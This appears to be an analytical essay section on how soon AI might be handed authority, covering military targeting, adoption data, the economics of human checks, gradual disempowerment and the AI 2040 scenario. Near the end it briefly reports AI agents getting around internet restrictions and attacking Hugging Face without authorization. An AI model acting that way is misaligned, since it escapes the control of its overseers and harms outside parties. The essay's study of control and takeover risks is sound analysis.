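The second premise, that the machine judges well enough, depends on how much a wrong strike costs. Suppose an AI proposes 100 targets an hour, of which 90 are genuine. Without human approval, the force strikes all 100. With approval, officers have time to look at only 40, approve the 36 genuine ones among them and miss one of the four false ones. If a wrong strike does as much damage to the war effort as k good strikes do good, the results are:

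Without approval: 90 − 10k

With approval: 36 − k

The two forces do equally well when k, the harm done by a wrong strike, is 6. The faster force does better if the harm is lower, as it might be in a battle between armored forces in an empty desert, but worse if the strike hits its own troops or a school. Boarding a Chinese ship over nuclear cargo that didn't exist could have done more harm than any number of good strikes could make up for, so an average like this one is a poor guide to rare disasters.

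People have made this mistake with much simpler machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as missiles, and its operators had very little time to check this. Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee good judgment. Lacey repeats a report that commanders using Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people to attack, had only 20 seconds per target early in the Gaza war. Approving targets that quickly adds little human judgment, even though it causes little delay.

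The third premise is that links and data survive. Jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, which favors drones that can finish an attack alone. But it also cuts drones off from the central system that Petraeus describes, so it hinders AI battle management as much as human battle management. Ukrainian and Russian units also get around jamming by steering drones through long fiber-optic cables, which keeps the human pilot in control.

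Data can also be false or out of date even when the link works. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads American special operations forces, warned that enemies with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). He said his own staff had played pranks with AI, and that people who were not in on them probably could not have spotted the fakes. If a machine acts on such material within seconds, nobody has time to question it, and an enemy who learns what the machine fires at can build decoys to match. Data can also be wrong without any enemy deception, as the Americans' own database was in Minab.

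Winning the early engagements may not be enough to win the war, either. Dear agrees with Lacey that machines will outpace people in combat but is 90% confident that a quick knockout blow will remain an illusion. If both sides have such machines, he expects long wars in which each side keeps canceling out the other's advances, and insurgencies that continue after a state has fallen. He reasons that violence in war is meant to change people's decisions, and choosing targets faster does not necessarily make an enemy government give in sooner. He would expect a side to be almost sure of winning only if it alone had superintelligence.

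So the argument is strong for missile defense and for drones that have lost contact with their pilots. It is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed targets, and weakest for decisions such as whether to board the Chinese ship, where a last look at the evidence stopped the operation.

### What the rules require and what commanders promise

The United States has no general ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon's main directive on the subject, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from that review.

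The directive does not define an appropriate level of human judgment, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a group of drones that then pick their own targets in that area. The written rule therefore allows more than commanders promise in public. According to TechSpot, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, said people will always make the final decision on whether, when and at what to fire. After DASH 2, the Air Force general on the project said a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

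The rules are less clear about AI that only supplies information. The Pentagon is giving advanced AI tools to its three million civilian and military personnel, at every classification level, under a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026. But officials and analysts told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single set of guidelines for using these tools, according to The Indian Express. A source familiar with the policy said there was little clear guidance on how to keep AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or the military's own troops.

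In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement leaves a similar gap. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system, including in conventional sensors and intelligence, could still give leaders false confidence in what they know. The agreement does not rule out a president ordering a launch because an AI has misread a radar signal.

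## From doing the work to being put in charge

The last step toward an early takeover is for institutions to let AI decide and act alone once it does the work better than people. They could be slow to adopt AI, or use it every day and still refuse to give it that authority. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. The number of models a hospital uses doesn't show whether AI or doctors make the diagnoses.

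### How many firms use AI

The best figures on adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of American firms every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms said they used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' plans implied 22% within six months. The share was still between 17% and 20% in early May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, so firms did roughly what they had planned.

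Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Until November 2025 the survey covered only AI used in producing goods or services, but it now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the jump at that point therefore came from the new wording.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in each period. Among American firms, that ratio rose from 18:82 to 22:78 in eight months, a factor of about 1.28. If it keeps growing at that rate, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029 and 90% by about 2035. These dates could easily be off by a year or more, because the 18% and 22% figures are rounded.

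Large firms are much more likely to use AI. Weighted by employment, the share of firms using it rises from 18% to 32%, and among very large firms in information, finance and professional services it is 50–60%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, so only about 8% of all firms (43% of 18%) use it in four or more.

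The use of AI agents is also spreading faster than their effect on profit. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Some of the new agents may be useless. Others may save money that companies have to pass on to customers because of competition, which would leave profits flat.

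Something similar happens in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI does not speed up limit the number of releases, and faster programming does not give users more time for new programs.

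The Census counts a firm as an AI user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents place all its orders. Its figures are therefore good evidence of the delay in using AI, but they show almost nothing about how much authority firms give it.

### When it pays to stop checking

Whether a firm should let AI act alone depends on what a human check costs and what it prevents. Let e be the chance that the AI's decision is a mistake, d the chance that a person would catch the mistake, and L the loss if nobody does. If a check costs c, including the delay, it is worth making when:

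e × d × L > c

Suppose a supermarket's AI gets one milk order in 100 wrong, each mistake costs $100, and the manager would catch half of them. Checking an order then saves 50 cents on average. If each check costs $2 of the manager's time, the supermarket should stop checking. Now suppose an AI recommends a factory investment, with a one in 20 chance of a mistake that would lose $10 million, and the board would catch half of such mistakes. The board's review saves $250,000 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $50,000.

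If AI improved until only one recommendation in 100 was wrong, the factory review would save only $50,000 and no longer be worth doing. People may also become worse at catching the mistakes of a system that knows more than they do. So the premise that better AI leads to a handover is reasonable, within limits.

However, the board has to know the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100, someone needs to see about 300 decisions in a row without a mistake. A chain of 300 supermarkets that order milk daily makes that many decisions in a day, and could find out within a week whether they were right. A board that makes ten large investments a year would need 30 years, plus however long the last investments take to succeed or fail. An AI could therefore be good enough to set a company's budget long before the company had enough evidence to justify letting it.

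Companies could shorten the wait by pooling their records. If 100 firms used the same system, together they would make 300 such decisions in under four months. They would still have to wait for the results, and most companies are reluctant to tell competitors which of their investments failed.

Customers also seem to trust AI sooner in a setting they already know. Observer (2026) reports that Walmart's test of OpenAI's Instant Checkout produced underwhelming results, whereas about half of the users of Walmart's own app have tried its built-in chatbot. Chatbot users' average orders are 35% larger than other customers'. But people who planned to buy more may have been more likely to use the chatbot, so it may not have made them spend more.

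### The case for slow change

In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long delay. They argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that better models do little to remove the obstacles to deployment. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. Users then have to learn how to work with it, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from legal practice. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

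Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects eventually, as electricity did. When American factories began switching from steam to electricity in the late 19th century, many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about two more decades to reach half.

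Institutions can resist change even when everyone sees the harm in staying the same. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology. They also think recursive self-improvement would make little difference, since an AI that improves its own design does not change a law or retrain a workforce by doing so. They write that people should not become more confident in this view after a disappointing model, or less confident after a breakthrough.

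That makes the argument hard to undermine with new benchmark results, but also hard to test. It makes clearer predictions about how fast institutions change, though their own example of slow users shows that change can be slow or sudden. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, so in this case a single product change removed a barrier that had lasted for months.

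The electricity comparison is also weakest if AI becomes as capable as forecast. Such an AI could design the new factory, train its workers and explain to the owner why the old layout wasted power, none of which an electric motor could do. It could write a company's reorganization plan in an afternoon, but the company would still have to renegotiate contracts, close departments and win over people who expect to lose from the change.

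Even observers impressed by AI think that kind of change is some way off. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed for Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, thinks the technology is advancing extremely fast but companies will take a while to work out how to restructure around it. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter, made a similar point in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026). After Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's test, he warned that the record would not by itself persuade American companies to give up control.

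### Could AI join a firm like a new employee?

If AI could take over a person's job as it stands, learning the work from colleagues and using the same software, a firm could skip much of the reorganization that electrification required, just as it can hire an accountant without rebuilding its offices. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and he expects it to spread more like skilled laborers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains.

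Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He adds that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few extra years of diffusion hardly matter. He accepts that current systems are not close to AGI and compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

He expects robots to spread quickly too, because they would pay for themselves so fast. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour:

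$30,000 ÷ $30 an hour = 1,000 hours ≈ 6 weeks

This estimate leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing power to run the AI, but even if the real payback took ten times as long, few factory owners would turn down the investment. Binder also thinks a few tasks that only people can do would not hold the economy back for long. If people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That assumes the freed workers can do the remaining task, but former truck drivers, for example, could not quickly become surgeons.

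The comparison with a new employee works better for tasks than for authority. A firm may hire an accountant in a month, but she usually takes years to become finance director. Over those years her superiors see how she handles bad news, and they know that she could lose her job or go to prison if she cheats them. Neither threat works on software in the same way. Copies of one AI also share its faults, so a thousand firms that use it as finance director may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human directors would make different mistakes at different times.

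New companies could avoid much of this delay by building around AI from the start, since they would have no old departments to close or finance director to replace. But they would have to win customers from established firms. A company that starts with 1% of its market and doubles its share every year would need about 5.6 years (log₂ 50) to reach half. Hardly any company grows that fast for that long, and in banking or medicine a new company would also need licenses first.

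### Handing over because rivals do

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that the handover could happen faster. Firms and governments, they argue, serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can do the work better, an institution that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and each small handover makes the next one easier. Machines could end up running the world without anyone choosing that outcome or any AI seizing power.

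Suppose two supermarket chains each make a profit of 3% of sales. One lets AI run its purchasing without human checks, saves 1% of sales and cuts its prices by that amount. The other can match the lower prices and lose a third of its profit, keep its prices and lose customers, or hand its purchasing over to AI as well. It would be under far less pressure if its profit were 30% of sales.

Stock trading firms already let programs buy and sell without approval, because a trader who stops to check each order loses to one who doesn't. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, and the firm soon lost its independence. Its rivals went on letting programs trade. Trading suits machines unusually well, though, because it involves a huge number of small decisions and a firm can add up its losses every evening. Competition gives a board much less reason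 to let AI choose a factory site, since a week spent checking is short compared with the years the factory will operate.

Letting AI act alone could bring large economic gains. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares simulations in which AI systems act as independent agents with simulations in which they serve as tools for people. Annual growth is higher with agents, by 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 points at the median. Over 20 years, the median difference would make the economy about 1.7 times as large (1.026²⁰ ≈ 1.67). RAND's own figure for 2045 is 3.6 times, probably because a few simulations with enormous growth pull up the average. The model also assumes that deployment goes smoothly, but whether it will is in dispute.

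Competition puts pressure only on institutions that have competitors. A city has one planning office, and a country has one central bank and usually one air traffic control system, which helps explain why the old equipment is still there. These institutions could use AI for decades without giving it authority. Governments do compete with foreign governments, and Binder thinks this would make it very hard for any country to refuse full automation. If the United States banned it and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If an economy doubled every year, a two-year lead would become a fourfold advantage in production, including weapons production. In war, the need for speed adds to the pressure where seconds decide a fight.

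Firms and governments can weaken this pressure by agreeing on common rules, as they do with limits on truckers' hours. A law that required a human check on large purchases would cost both supermarket chains the same, so neither would lose customers by obeying it. The rule would have to cover every competitor, which is much easier to arrange for supermarkets in one country than for armies.

### The growth claims of *AI 2040*

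*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed account of how people might deliberately hand over an economy to AI. It presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The economy still changes faster than any in history. Accounts of the scenario differ, partly because its authors keep revising it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, while Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) is based on the scenario's text.

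| Account | Growth | Americans in paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, Please! | 50% in 2032, then averaging 100% a year through 2037 | Falls to 12% |
| Rodriguez and Cox | About 85% by 2032–33 | 8% by 2036–37 |
| Hamamoto | About 50% in 2032 | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |

Growth of 50% followed by five annual doublings would make the economy 48 times as large (1.5 × 2⁵). Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds this premise so absurd that he doubts the rest of the scenario. He accepts that AGI and superintelligence could arrive soon, but argues that an economy cannot change that fast, however good the technology, and that voters would not allow it. In *Faster, Please!* he mentions that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

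Most economists would agree with him on growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them to assume that by 2030 AI had reached the level of highly competent chief executives and robots could do every task in an autonomous factory. They gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. If it came true, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% a year, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than otherwise. Karger (2026) reports that they expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, rather than to 8% or 12% within a decade. The economists and the AI Futures Project picture similar machines, so they disagree mainly about economics.

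Binder explains that growth could be so much faster because an economy that could build its own workers would profit from reinvesting far more of its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no workers. From official 2017 data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with no new technology, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

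But Binder's calculation gives only limited support to *AI 2040*. He finds that, starting from today's economy with AGI already available, total output would still take several years to double once, because robots and the machines to build them are scarce. In Hamamoto's account, growth reaches 50% a year in 2032, enough to double an economy in 1.7 years, and AI doesn't match top experts in every field until three years later. Binder deliberately leaves out new technology, which might close the gap, but he also counts physical goods, which are easier to multiply than a year of schooling or a court hearing. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, an older review, put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even and warned against confidence in either direction.

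The scenario's answer to the backlash is a citizen's dividend funded by fees on robots and computing power. Hamamoto reports that it starts at $45,000 a person in 2032. Voters who lost their jobs would have far more money than before, though they might still object to losing work that gave them status or a say in how things are run. If growth were much slower, the government could not afford the payments. Pethokoukis's criticism would then weaken the plan's political prospects as well as its arithmetic, but it would not show that the technology is far off or that a deal with China is impossible.

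*AI 2040* also separates doing the work from being in charge. In Hamamoto's account, AI and robots do about 85% of all labor by economic value in 2035, yet people keep final control for several more years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that around 2040, once people are certain that the AIs share their aims, governments give AI the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. They hand over these decisions because they fear a human coup or a nuclear war more than they fear the AIs, but human leaders continue to make policy. Hamamoto adds that people hand over so much to AI that they could no longer shut it all down.

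### Choosing to go slower

Developers and governments can also delay a takeover by holding back AI, for reasons different from those that slow its diffusion. Someone who expects a pause may predict a late takeover even if she thinks the technology could be ready next year and every company would rush to use it.

The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Agents' unauthorized actions that year, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, reduced trust in agents working alone.

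A two-week pause hardly changes the forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks is an eighth of a doubling, and a company may catch up afterwards using the chips it kept buying during the pause. A longer slowdown requires rivals to agree. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone, and OpenAI promised to match it.

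The US government declined to slow the industry down. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he and six technology companies signed on September 29 is voluntary. But according to Binder, his administration temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. New York State also imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centers, as Faster, Please! reports, though developers may build elsewhere.

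Even the people who recommend a long slowdown think it is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. Hamamoto cites a later revision that lowers this to 3–15% and gives a race at nearly full speed a 25–50% chance. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, but he considers every alternative worse.

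A pause in AI development might delay the handover by less than its own length, because institutions could use the time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still, over 20 years, transform society as much as the internet did. For example, if AI could set company budgets in 2030 and boards needed ten years to trust it, they would hand over budgeting in 2040. A five-year pause would delay that ability until 2035. If boards spent the pause testing weaker systems on smaller budgets, they might then need only six more years and hand over budgeting in 2041, one year later than without the pause.
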